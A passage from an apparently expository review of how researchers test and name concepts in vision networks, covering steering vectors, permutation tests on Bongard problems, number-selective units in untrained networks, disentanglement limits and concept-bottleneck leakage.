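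At the best layer, steering succeeded in 75.4% of cases for emotions, 58.7% for objects, 25.7% for styles and 25.3% for abstract concepts, averaged over six models. The researchers also measured how evenly success was spread across layers, on a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (the same in every layer). The average score was 0.071 for objects and 0.429 for abstract concepts. They conclude that models store objects in specific layers and distribute abstract concepts across the network.

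This conclusion depends on the measure. When the descriptions were scored by their similarity in meaning to the concept, the evenness was 0.024 for objects and 0.038 for abstract concepts. When the measure was the change in the concept word's logit, the evenness was 0.932 for objects and 0.942 for abstract concepts. The two kinds of concept are therefore about equally concentrated by the first measure and about equally spread out by the second.

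A low success rate can also make the spread across layers look even. Suppose steering works in only 3 of 30 layers, and the judge records a success 2% of the time in the other layers. The evenness is 0.33 if steering succeeds 60% of the time in those three layers, and 0.52 if it succeeds 25% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since emotions had the highest success rate and a fairly even spread (0.341).

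The pictures differed between categories too. The pairs for objects were the same photograph with and without the object, so the subtraction removed nearly everything else. The vectors for abstract concepts came from comparing stock photographs for a word with those for its opposite, such as "peace" and "war". The resulting vector may encode doves, landscapes and battlefields as well as peace, which may be part of why abstract concepts are difficult to steer.

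Deng and colleagues also subtracted the vectors to test whether the models depended on them. The models then mentioned the object much less often, yet the logit for its name rose so much that its exponential grew by a factor of a million or more. The researchers suggest that the model compensates by drawing more on the image through cross-attention layers, which let text positions look up image information separately. But according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, Qwen3-VL, one of the models Deng's team tested, has no such layers and receives the image as part of its input sequence.

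A simpler explanation is that a word's probability also depends on the logits for other words. If the logit for "cat" rises by 14, its exponential grows by a factor of about 1.2 million, but "cat" still becomes less likely if the logits for other words rise by 20. Without seeing those logits, we can't conclude that anything compensates for the missing vector.

The researchers' last experiment is closest to visual concept problems. They made a vector from geometry diagrams with and without auxiliary lines, extra lines that help solve a problem. Adding it raised the logits of words such as "parallel" but not of words such as "connect", and it hardly improved the answers. Gemma3-27B, the best of the three models tested, gained 1.6 percentage points. Deng and colleagues see this as a gap between perceiving the lines and reasoning with them. However, an average over many diagrams contains little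 information about where the line belongs in each one, so the vector might not have helped even a model that reasons well about geometry.

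## Checking an explanation against chance and rival descriptions

Interventions can show that a model depends on a feature without settling what the feature represents. A name such as "number" may be a lucky guess, or a rival such as "ink" may fit better. Seven checks make these mistakes less likely, and a study would carry them out roughly in this order:

1. Name the concept before looking at the results, and write down which problems it should apply to.
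2. Hold out problems, so that the explanation comes from some problems and the test from others.
3. Match the pictures on confounds such as ink.
4. Repeat the analysis on an untrained network.
5. Retrain the network from other starting weights.
6. Have people label problems or features without knowing what the analysis found.
7. Report the problems where the explanation fails.

### A permutation test on nine problems

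Suppose raters who haven't seen the results mark three of nine problems as "number". If the network represents number, these three problems should mix with one another more than other problems do. The analyst gives each pair of problems a mixing score, such as the share of one problem's nearest neighbours that come from the other, and averages the three scores within the marked trio. The analyst then does the same for every other trio. There are

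$$\binom{9}{3}=\frac{9\times 8\times 7}{3\times 2\times 1}=84$$

ways to choose three problems from nine. If the marks have nothing to do with the network, the marked trio is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 84. The p-value is the share of trios that score at least as high as the marked one, counting the marked one itself. If two others match or beat it, the p-value is 3/84, or 0.036. If none does, it is 1/84, or about 0.012, and no result can give a smaller one.

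That limits how many concepts an analyst can test. With three concepts, the analyst can divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by three to get 0.017, which only a first-place result passes. With five, the threshold is 0.01, and no result can pass. The 2022 reading of "number" rested on only two of nine problems. There are 36 ways to choose two, so its smallest possible p-value would have been 0.028, even if the researchers had named the concept beforehand.

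The test has to shuffle problems because the raters marked problems, not individual points. Each problem gives 36 points, one for each pair of pictures from opposite groups, so nine problems give 324. Shuffling the points would produce much smaller p-values, but they would be misleading, because points from the same problem share pictures and a drawing style and so aren't independent evidence.

Using all 100 problems removes the limit. The web index of Bongard problems lists 17 of them under "number", and there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 17 from 100. That is too many to score, but 10,000 random choices are enough for p-values down to about 0.0001.

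A more important reason to use all 100 problems is that the 2022 map shows only the nine where the agent earned the highest rewards. An agent with a concept of number should do well on number problems in general. This agent learned good features for about 27 of the 100 problems, so if number had nothing to do with its success, we would expect four or five of the 17 number problems to be among them. Finding 12 would support the reading that the agent has a concept of number, while finding only four would count against it, even if those four mixed well. The map can't distinguish these cases because it includes only the nine best problems.

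With a hundred problems, the analyst can also hold some out, for example by using half to choose the layer, the mixing score and the wording of the concept, and running the test once on the other half. Problems 85 to 91 all involve counting parts or elements, so it would be best to keep them on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test would contain near-copies of problems used to develop the explanation.

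Even a very small p-value rules out only chance, not other explanations such as differences in ink. Number problems probably have larger ink differences than most other problems, so they would mix even in a network that measured only ink. Shuffling the labels among problems with similar ink differences would help, but testing new pictures would be better.

### Pictures that separate number from ink

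Number can't vary while everything else stays the same. Going from one square to four must change the size of each square, the total length of the outlines or the total area, and usually more than one of these:

| Picture | Side of each square | Total outline | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 24 | 96 | 576 |
| Four, same size | 24 | 384 | 2,304 |
| Four, same total area | 12 | 192 | 576 |
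| Four, same total outline | 6 | 96 | 144 |
| Four, less of both | 4 | 64 | 64 |

If the squares are solid, the amount of ink depends on their total area. If they are outlines, as in many of Bongard's drawings, it depends on the total length of the outlines, so four squares with the same total area as one would still use twice as much ink. Using all the rows together solves this problem. If a feature has about the same value for all four pictures of four squares but a different value for the single square, it can't be responding to the total outline length, the total area or the size of each square. Spacing needs similar treatment, because four squares in a fixed region are denser than one.

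Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, also consider it impossible to control these properties fully. They instead generated dot pictures that vary along three independent dimensions: number, size and spacing. Size, for example, combines the area of each dot with the total area of all the dots. One way to keep size constant is to fix the product of these two areas, so that when the number of dots quadruples, each dot's area halves and the total area doubles.

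They trained 144 networks on these pictures without labels, then trained a classifier on each network's features to judge which of two pictures had more dots. For each property, they calculated an angle, where a smaller angle means the property better explains the classifier's choices. After one pass through the training pictures, total perimeter had the smallest angle (11.7°), ahead of number (15.6°). After 200 passes, number was at 4.5° and perimeter at 16.0°. A study that matched only the total area would have left perimeter free to vary, so researchers might have credited the early networks with a sense of number.

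*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a procedure for making controlled pictures of real objects. Its 10,800 images show 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures under six conditions. The baseline keeps the size of each object fixed. A second condition fixes the objects' total area, and a third fixes the perimeter of the region that contains them, so they become more crowded as their number grows. The other three keep the baseline's positions and sizes but remove texture, then shape, then colour.

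The four better vision-language models in the comparison counted about as well with a fixed total area (79.1%) as in the baseline (77.8%), while the three weaker ones improved from 20.2% in the baseline to 32.2%. The models therefore don't seem to need the total area to grow with the number of objects. But fixing the area also makes a single object 500 pixels wide instead of 50, which may make small groups easier to see.

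The same study reports that linear probes can read number from early layers of the vision encoder. However, the probes' training images showed coloured dots of a fixed size, so the total area rose in exact proportion to the number of dots. A probe that used only total area would have done as well. The benchmark includes a fixed-area condition that could separate number from area, so repeating the probes on it would be an obvious next step.

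### Number units without training

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 items. Some images had dots of random size and spacing, some had the same total area and density for every number, and some had varied shapes inside a region of constant extent. They called a unit number-selective if its response varied significantly with the number of items (p < 0.01) but not with the type of image, and there was no interaction between the two. Of 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria. Each had a preferred number and responded less to numbers further from it, as some neurons in monkeys do.

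About 370 units would pass by chance, since 1% of unresponsive units would seem to respond to number and nearly all of those would also meet the other two conditions. The number that actually passed is about ten times as large.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the apparent number selectivity of units comes from using too few images. The original study used seven images for each combination of number and image type. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

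Zhang and Wu's criticism is partly right, but their result probably has a different explanation. Units that respond to nothing relevant should pass about 1% of the time however many images there are, because the significance test accounts for sample size. A drop to zero suggests that the units failed the other part of the criterion, which requires no significant difference between image types. With enough images, even a tiny difference becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. Nasr and colleagues had treated a lack of evidence for such a difference as evidence that there was none, and Zhang and Wu's experiment exposes this mistake. But it shows only that hardly any unit is completely unaffected by how the dots look, and many units could still follow number closely. Comparing the sizes of the effects of number and appearance would be more informative than testing whether each is significant.

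Zhang and Wu also trained a network to count. With 100 images per combination, about 60% of its units remained number-selective. When they varied object sizes 50% more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, and no units remained number-selective with the same number of images. Matched pictures therefore support an explanation only for the range of sizes and shapes they cover.

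Untrained networks pose the more serious challenge to the 2019 study. Using the original set of images, Zhang and Wu found that 12.8% of the units in untrained networks were also number-selective. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes a study in which such units were enough to compare numbers, even when the total area or the size of the dots pointed to the opposite answer. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirms that untrained networks have many of these units, though they respond less consistently and their responses usually peak at the highest or lowest numbers.

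Simple filters may explain much of a network's sensitivity to number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* attributes number sensitivity to filters that respond to spots differing from their surroundings, combined with a step that scales down each response according to the activity around it. Such a network could respond about equally to large and small dots, so its total response would rise with the number of dots without it having learned any concept.

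*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that networks with random weights have units selective for 39 of 1,000 object classes, so selectivity without training isn't limited to number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

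Finding a number feature in an untrained network undermines the claim that the trained network learned it. The feature isn't necessarily an illusion, because untrained networks can contain real information about number. But an explanation based on training has to account for the difference between the two networks.

### What training adds

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, before and after training. The share of number-selective units in one layer fell from 7.7% to 5.7%. Training made the remaining units more selective, but a linear classifier that compared the numbers of dots in two pictures was only slightly more accurate with the trained network's features (85.4%) than with the untrained network's (84.5%).

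The two networks differed much more when the cues conflicted, meaning that the picture with the higher proportion of white dots contained fewer of them. For example, one picture might have three white dots out of four and the other five out of ten. The classifier had to choose the picture with the higher proportion. Its accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network's features, which is about chance, and 60.6% with the trained network's. The trained network's features gave 78.9% when the cues agreed, so the number of white dots still interfered a good deal.

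Cho and colleagues then measured the angle between the directions in which the vectors vary with number and with proportion. Training increased this angle in all 12 models they tested, so the two quantities interfered less with each other. Training on photographs with shuffled labels reduced the angle below that of the untrained network. This control is useful because it keeps the photographs and the amount of training the same but gives the network nothing sensible to learn from the labels.

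Artificially changing the angle between the directions for number and those for proportion in the trained networks' vectors had little effect on how well classifiers could read either quantity. But the larger the angle was, the less removing one quantity's directions damaged the other quantity. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network represents number separately from proportion.

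### Difference vectors from untouched encoders

Haim and McNamee applied several of these checks to difference vectors. They used two encoders, DINOv3 and MAE, which had learned from images without labels, without training them further. They compared the encoders with raw pixels compressed to 1,024 numbers, a randomly weighted network of DINOv3's design, and that network's first step alone, which turns image patches into vectors.

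On Bongard-LOGO, MAE's nearest-centroid accuracy was 60.8%, a little below DINOv3's 64.2%. The controls scored between 49.5% and 52.1%. Haim and McNamee chose the layer using training problems and tested it on others. The advantage over every control was significant in a permutation test that treated each problem as one observation.

The results on Bongard-OpenWorld's photographs are weaker. DINOv3 scored 58.2% and MAE 55.8%, while the controls scored between 52.2% and 54.3%. Both trained encoders were significantly better than chance and the controls weren't, but this doesn't show that the encoders were better than the controls. MAE's lead over pixels is only about two points, and DINOv3's score alone has a standard error of 2.5 points.

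The main experiment used pairs of grids from ARC tasks. Each pair's "intuition vector" was the embedding of the output grid minus that of the input grid. A program supplied 500 pairs for each of 794 tasks, or 397,000 in total. Each pair's vector was then matched to the task with the closest average vector, with that pair left out of the average.

This method identified the right task for 87.2% of pairs with DINOv3 and 86.9% with MAE. An untrained network and pixels are better baselines than guessing, which would succeed 0.13% of the time. The untrained network reached 38.3%, about 300 times the rate of guessing, and pixels reached 43.9%. If a task always adds a large red frame, the change in pixels is similar in every pair, and random weights preserve much of that similarity. Training may have contributed the gap of more than 40 points between these baselines and the trained encoders. In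 the first layer, the trained encoders scored about 26–28%, below the untrained network. They improved in later layers, while the untrained network stayed between 35% and 38% throughout.

Many ARC tasks use particular colours, so the vectors might have identified tasks by colour. To test this, Haim and McNamee randomly swapped the nine non-black colours, applying the same swap to a pair's input and output. When they recoloured only the pair to be classified, the trained encoders' accuracy fell to 58–60%. When they also recoloured every reference pair, each with its own random swap, accuracy recovered to 75.5–77.5%. Colours then carried no information about the task, and averaging over many recolourings left mostly what the pairs had in common apart from colour. The controls' accuracy recovered by less than three points. Colour thus accounts for roughly ten points of the trained encoders'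 original accuracy, rather than the nearly 30 suggested by recolouring only the classified pair.

Rotating or reflecting the grids made even less difference. When every reference pair was in a different orientation from the pair being classified, the trained encoders reached about 84% and the controls reached at most 33%.

Neither test changes the size of the grids or the number of coloured cells, so a task that always doubles the number of coloured cells could still be recognisable by that increase. The results show that the vectors carry information about the transformation beyond colour and orientation, but they don't show which property of the transformation that information describes.

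### Where trained and untrained networks looked the same

Haim and McNamee also tested whether the average vector from a task's example pairs points in the same direction as the vector of its test pair. In the trained encoders, the average angle between them ranged from 34.3° to 54.6°, depending on the encoder and the set of tasks. Vectors from different tasks were nearly at right angles. But the same-task angles in the untrained controls covered nearly the same range, from 32.6° to 55.6°, so the alignment in the trained encoders does not show that general training on pictures teaches a network the direction of an abstract rule.

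On this measure, only shuffling the cells distinguished the networks. Haim and McNamee randomly rearranged the cells of the correct output, which kept its size and the count of each colour but destroyed its pattern. The angle increased by 15.2–18.9° in the trained encoders, by 4.6–7.1° in the untrained controls and by 2.5–4.6° for pixels. Most of the agreement in direction therefore seems to come from simple properties such as size and colour counts. The trained encoders are also sensitive to how the cells are arranged.

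This result could also have arisen because a shuffled grid looks like noise, and an encoder trained on natural images might react strongly to noise, whatever the task. An orderly wrong answer would be a better comparison, for example one with the correct shape in the wrong place. It would have the same size and colours as the right answer but wouldn't look unusual.

A more practical test was to add the intuition vector to the embedding of a new input and look for the closest output in the dataset. On the first version of ARC, the vector raised the share of correct first choices by about 31 percentage points for the trained encoders, 16 for the untrained controls and 4 for pixels. The trained encoders had more room to improve, since without the vector they found only 30.5–32.0% of the answers, compared with 48.1% for pixels, but they still finished ahead, with 61–63%. In a much larger pool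 of 368,442 outputs, the vector again helped the trained encoders most, but pixels did about as well overall.

Finally, they trained a separate network to draw the answer from the new input and the intuition vector. With the correct vector, it got 70.2% of cells right. With a vector from another task, it changed the grid in the wrong way and got 40.1%, less than the 54.5% it would have got by copying the input. The network clearly uses the vector, but they tried it only with DINOv3, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could have learned to use vectors from an untrained encoder.

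### Other starting weights

Training starts from random weights, so the encoder and the untrained control are each one of many possible networks. Haim and McNamee used a single random draw for the untrained network but averaged ten draws for the version with only the first step. Other draws are unlikely to close the large gap between 87.2% and 38.3%, but they might change smaller differences, such as those in the retrieval tests.

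Testolin and colleagues varied the starting weights and the number of units across their 144 networks and found that the results differed little. Cho and colleagues trained 20 versions of AlexNet for each of their main training conditions and five for each of the others. If a pattern appears in all five runs, it may still be absent from up to about 45% of networks trained the same way, at the 95% confidence level. If it appears in all 20 runs, that limit falls to about 14%.

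Unit 731 in one run needn't correspond to unit 731 in another, so a comparison between runs should use something that doesn't depend on how the units are numbered, such as a similarity table or the mixing of problems. A result that appears in only one run could still correctly describe that network, but it wouldn't support a general claim about what networks learn from such training.

### What examples leave undecided

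Any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that this makes existing methods unreliable, because they all require someone to specify or recognise a concept from instances. The instances are only part of a concept's extension (the collection of things it applies to), and even the full extension doesn't determine the concept's meaning.

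Räz applies two arguments from philosophy. Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument is that the best explanation on a limited list may be false because the true one isn't on it. The argument applies to any method that matches units with a fixed set of labels. Letting a person look at the pictures removes the fixed list, but then the same part of a picture has several meanings, a problem W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference. Where people see an aeroplane, the network might detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

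Räz proposes combining methods that depend on different assumptions, such as concept vectors and generated images that activate a unit. If the methods agree, researchers should be more confident that the network has a concept, though agreement can't prove it. Räz also suggests synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts, such as the body parts of an animal, so that researchers can check what the methods find.

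Combining methods helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If three methods each accept a wrong name 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three accept it in 0.8% of cases. But if a probe, a similarity table and a concept vector all use the same pictures, and the amount of ink in those pictures rises with the number of objects, all three can wrongly accept "number" as the name of a feature that responds to ink. Their joint error rate may then stay close to 20%. An independent check therefore needs different pictures as well as a different method.

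Controlled pictures can distinguish between rival descriptions that someone has listed. The squares in the table distinguish number from outline, area and size, but "number of figures" and "number of connected patches of ink" give the same count for all of them. A dashed circle separates these two descriptions because it is one figure made of many patches. Two overlapping circles also separate them because they are two figures in one patch. Someone could then propose another description that fits all the pictures so far, and this could continue indefinitely.

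In practice, the remaining rival descriptions soon make the same predictions for nearly every picture anyone would show the network, so choosing between them matters less and less. A claim such as "this feature follows the number of separate figures, from one to five, at these sizes" can be well supported even if it doesn't settle which concept of number the network represents. The choice matters again when the pictures change. For example, Zhang and Wu's counting network seemed to represent number until the objects varied more in size.

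### How reliably people name features

The evidence on how reliably people name features is mostly indirect. The average person in *Bongard in Wonderland* solved fewer than half of the hundred problems. Naming a unit from its top pictures may well be harder, because Bongard chose his pictures to lead people to a rule, while a unit may not follow any rule that people have words for. An analyst, unlike someone solving a Bongard problem, can ask for more pictures. But experts can also be wrong for years, if Cammarata is right that the neuron once described as a mixture of cats and cars detects a V shape.

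A more direct measurement would have several people label the same problems or features separately, without knowing the analysis or each other's answers. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two raters each mark 17 of 100 problems as "number" and agree on 90 of them. If they had marked problems at random, they would have agreed on about 72. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

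$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.72}{1-0.72}\approx 0.65.$$

The raters would agree on only 12 number problems, and each would have marked five that the other didn't. A permutation test could then give quite different results depending on whose labels it used.

It would also help to mix in decoys, such as pictures that activate units in an untrained network or pictures chosen at random. If people name these as confidently as the real features, their confidence is no evidence that a name is right. Agreement isn't enough either, since two people can both see cats and miss the V shape that activates the unit. A better test is to give the name to someone new and have them predict which unseen pictures will activate the unit.

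All of these tests produce some failures, and leaving them out can reverse the impression a study gives. In the experiment with white dots, Cho and colleagues report that a network trained only on random noise scored 72.5% when the cues conflicted, compared with 60.6% for the normally trained network. But the noise-trained network scored 52.3% when the cues agreed, barely better than guessing. Reporting only the result for conflicting cues would make training on noise look better than normal training. Cho and colleagues write that they don't know why the noise-trained network did so well on those cases.

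## Training a space whose features have names

Naming features after training is slow and error-prone, so some researchers choose the names first and design the space to match. They define each feature by hand, train a network to represent different properties in different coordinates, or make a network predict concepts that people have labelled and compute its answer from those predictions.

### A vocabulary written by hand

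Depeweg and colleagues built a solver for Bongard problems in which every feature has a definition. Standard image-processing code treats each connected patch of ink as a figure, recognises circles, triangles and rectangles, and measures properties such as position, size and convexity. A small formal language combines these features into rules. For problem 27, it can express "the pictures on the right contain more outlined figures than solid ones" by comparing the number of figures in two sets.

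The solver samples 300,000 candidate rules per problem and keeps those that are true of all six pictures on one side and none on the other. It favours short rules and rules that reuse the same parts. Because Bongard chose his pictures to communicate a rule, the solver also rejects, for example, any rule that mentions triangles if the problem contains none. This step greatly shrinks the search, and the researchers couldn't get the system to work without it.

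They ran it on 39 of Bongard's hundred problems and judged that it solved 35. In the other four, the intended rule was among the top five for each side, but a shorter rule ranked higher. Of the older solvers they discuss, RF4 solved 41 problems, but only after people had translated the pictures into logical formulas. Phaeaco worked directly from the pictures and reliably solved about ten.

A rule made of named features can still be wrong. In problem 66, the unconnected circles form a horizontal line on the left and a vertical line on the right. The solver correctly found that the circles on the left are at similar heights, but it also found that all the figures are, because it treated the connected circles as a single figure and used the position of its centre. Depeweg and colleagues also gave named measurements, such as area and perimeter, to an ordinary decision tree. For problem 71, which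 is about figures nested inside others, the tree separated the pictures by small accidental differences in perimeter, a rule that is easy to read but unrelated to nesting.

### The other 61 problems

Depeweg and colleagues left out problems that needed advanced image processing, such as those with overlapping figures, and problems that needed outside knowledge, such as recognising letters. They also left out problems whose rules the language could express only with a construct made for that one problem. The remaining 39 include 31 of Bongard's first 50 problems but only 8 of the last 50, which are generally harder.

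None of the counting problems, 85 to 91, is among them. The solver's code fixes what a figure is before comparing any pictures, the weakness Linhares predicted for systems that describe each picture separately.

A defined feature is limited to what its definition covers, so each new kind of concept needs new code. A language with a special construct for every problem would be little more than a list of answers.

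Systems that learn their features have the opposite strengths. Langenfeld and colleagues published the rule that their best system, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave for each of the hundred problems. Raters accepted 52 of the rules, counting problem 1. These covered 29 of the 61 problems that the hand-written language excludes, but only 23 of the 39 simpler problems that it includes, of which Depeweg's solver managed 35. Some of the gap on the simpler problems may come from grading, since Depeweg and colleagues judged their own results. The agent that Youssef and colleagues trained also did well on problems 43, 70 and 78, all outside the language, though it is far from clear what it learned from them.

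### Separating factors without labels

A second approach is to have a network find the properties itself and give each one its own coordinate. In such a disentangled representation, changing one property, such as size or position, changes only that property's coordinate. Most methods for this use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then redraws the picture from them. An extra term in the loss pushes these numbers to be statistically independent. A person would still have to name the coordinates, but that would be easy if each depended on only one property.

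Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone can't guarantee such a result. The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose a figure's size *a* and its height in the frame *b* vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. The probability density of a pair is

$$p(a,b)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2},$$

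which depends only on the distance of the point (*a*, *b*) from zero. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Because *u*² + *v*² = *a*² + *b*², the new numbers have exactly the same distribution and are also independent. A program that draws pictures from *a* and *b* could instead start from *u* and *v*, rotate them back and draw the same pictures equally often. But enlarging a figure changes both *u* and *v*. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair generated them.

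The theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously has infinitely many alternative sets in which every coordinate depends on every factor. If the factors don't follow bell curves, one can construct an alternative by stretching each into a bell curve, rotating, and undoing the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not help.

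Something similar happens with yes-or-no properties, which matter more in Bongard problems. Suppose a picture has two figures, each large or small with equal probability. We can describe the picture by whether the first is large and whether the second is large, or by whether the first is large and whether both are the same size. The properties in the second description are just as independent as those in the first. A Bongard problem about large figures needs the first description, and one about equal sizes needs the second, so there may be no single set of true factors to recover.

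The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, a method can work if it prefers certain solutions and the data suit that preference. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its independence term together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers also couldn't find a reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they took the settings that scored best on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials.

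The evidence on whether disentanglement helps with later tasks is mixed. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each space, and found that the classifiers did not reliably need fewer examples when the space was more disentangled. Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019) got a more positive result in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, which used puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. They trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the spaces of 360 models, and the networks learned faster and from fewer examples when the space was more disentangled. However, the puzzles' rules used the same factors that the disentanglement scores measure. Disentanglement might not help in the same way with a puzzle about whether two figures match in size.

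### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Labels can determine the right coordinates if pictures alone don't. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first predicts named concepts, such as "two figures" or "convex", from the picture, and learns from pictures in which people have labelled those concepts. The second computes the answer from these predictions alone. In principle, a person can see from the predictions why the model gave an answer, correct a wrong concept by hand and watch the answer change.

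The weak point is that a prediction is usually a number between 0 and 1, which has room for more than a yes or no. Suppose the only labelled concept is "two figures", but the task is to recognise pictures with a lot of ink. The first stage could learn these outputs:

| Picture | Output for "two figures" |
|---|---|
| One figure, little ink | 0.05 |
| One figure, a lot of ink | 0.15 |
| Two figures, little ink | 0.85 |
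| Two figures, a lot of ink | 0.95 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the concept prediction is correct for every picture, but a flexible second stage can still solve the ink task perfectly by answering "yes" to values near 0.15 and 0.95. This is called leakage, where a feature labelled with one concept carries information about another. Training the two stages together encourages leakage, because the small errors in the concept values add less to the loss than failing the task would.

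Perfect accuracy on the labels therefore doesn't show that the feature contains only the labelled concept. One test is to round each prediction to 0 or 1 before the second stage and see how far the second stage's accuracy falls. In the example, it would fall to chance if the four kinds of picture are equally common. Rounding won't reveal a simple confound, however, such as ink that always increases with the number of figures. Another test is to change only the ink and check that the output stays the same.

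Leakage also hides missing concepts. A bottleneck without leakage loses accuracy when its list lacks a concept that the task needs, as Depeweg's solver did on the 61 problems with its hand-written language. Leakage keeps the accuracy up, so nobody notices that the explanations have become wrong.

### The named rules of Triple-CFN

Song and Yuan (2024), in *Triple-CFN*, claim both high accuracy and an interpretable concept space. In their design, one network extracts a "concept" vector from a problem and another extracts "feature" vectors. An attention step then uses the concept to select among the features.

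The claim does not extend to Bongard-LOGO. A plain image network trained on all the problem types solved 88.1% of free-form problems, compared with 97.9% when it was trained on free-form problems alone. Song and Yuan concluded that the human categories conflict, and had their network learn its own. The full system solved 92.6% of free-form problems, 98.5% of basic shape problems, and about 78% of the problems in the two abstract concept sets. But they describe the concepts it learned as "inexplicable and elusive to human understanding".

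The interpretable version, Meta Triple-CFN, is for Raven-type puzzles from the PGM dataset, which come with descriptions of their rules. Training pulls one concept vector towards the description of the rule for shapes and another towards the rule for lines. The vectors identify the correct shape rule in 99.5% of puzzles and the correct line rule in 99.9%, and the model picks the right answer in 98.4%. Earlier systems mostly lost accuracy when they trained on such descriptions, but this one did not.

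These figures show that the concept vectors contain the rules, but not that the answers depend on them. Unlabelled information could affect the answers in at least two ways. Song and Yuan leave one extra concept vector unlabelled in case the descriptions are flawed, and the final score averages over all the vectors, including this one. The labels also constrain only each vector's average over several views of the puzzle, while the model computes its answer from the separate views. Two views with the values 0 and 2 have the same average as two views with the value 1, so the differences between views can carry unlabelled information. Song and Yuan report no test for this leakage. One simple test would be to remove the unlabelled vector. Another would be to replace the shape vector with one from a puzzle with a different rule and see whether the answer changes to match.

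The tests on new kinds of puzzle show more about what the labels achieved. In PGM, a rule such as "the number of shapes increases" combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. The table compares versions of the model trained without and with rule descriptions. Guessing among the eight options would give 12.5% accuracy.

| What is new in the test | Without descriptions (%) | With descriptions (%) |
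|---|---|---|
| Pairs of attributes | 29.2 | 98.0 |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Values between familiar ones | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Single rules | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Rules about line type | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| Values outside the familiar range | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Rules about shape colour | 12.6 | 13.2 |

The descriptions help a lot when familiar rules appear in new pairs, which is good evidence that they changed how the network represents rules. But they hardly help when a single rule is new, even if its relation, object type and attribute are all familiar from other rules. The network seems to have learned a name for each whole rule without learning the name's parts. So even if "increase" appears in a concept vector, the network usually won't apply it to a new attribute.

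### Drawing programs instead of pictures

Another way to get named features is to replace the images with symbolic descriptions. In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave language models the programs that drew the Bongard-LOGO images. Each program lists the type, length and angle of each stroke. In each of 2,000 problems, the models saw the programs for the twelve support images and then classified the program for a query image.

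The 12 models averaged 78.1% accuracy on free-form problems, 68.8% on basic shapes and 61.0% on human-designed abstract concepts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the images, stayed at about 50% on all three. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that these models can reason well enough and are limited mainly by how they represent pictures.

The comparison is between different models, though. Four of the models accept images, and with images alone they reached 62.6%, 57.1% and 57.5%. With all the programs and the query image, the same four reached 62.4%, 55.3% and 58.2%, so the symbols made practically no difference for them. Triple-CFN also did considerably better from pixels than the average language model did from programs, although Triple-CFN had trained on thousands of these problems.

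One of the study's controls suggests that the model may use a shortcut. When the researchers randomly reassigned the support images to the two groups, accuracy fell only to 70.6% on free-form problems and 60.1% on basic shapes. After the shuffle, the groups contain no information about the right answer, so a solver that relied on them should score about 50%. But the six positive examples share a concept, while the negative ones vary, so a model can do well by answering "positive" whenever the query closely resembles several other programs, regardless of their group. About three-quarters of the free-form advantage over chance survived the shuffle, so this shortcut may account for much of that advantage.

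Telling the models the rule raised accuracy by only about one point on free-form and basic problems and hardly at all on the abstract ones. If the main difficulty were finding the rule, this should have helped a lot. The models may instead have trouble applying a rule such as "convex" to a list of strokes and angles. Only the input features in this system have names, so what the language model computes from them is as hard to explain as before. The system also provides no way to get the programs from a picture.

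### Programs that check a rule

The system from Langenfeld and colleagues works from pictures and uses programs for only one step. A vision-language model proposes 12 rules in words. For each rule, it writes short Python programs that measure something in a picture and compare it with a threshold, such as how round a shape must be to count as compact. An automatic search tunes the threshold. If at least one program sorts 90% or more of the example pictures correctly, the best programs classify the new pictures by majority vote. Otherwise, the model classifies them directly.

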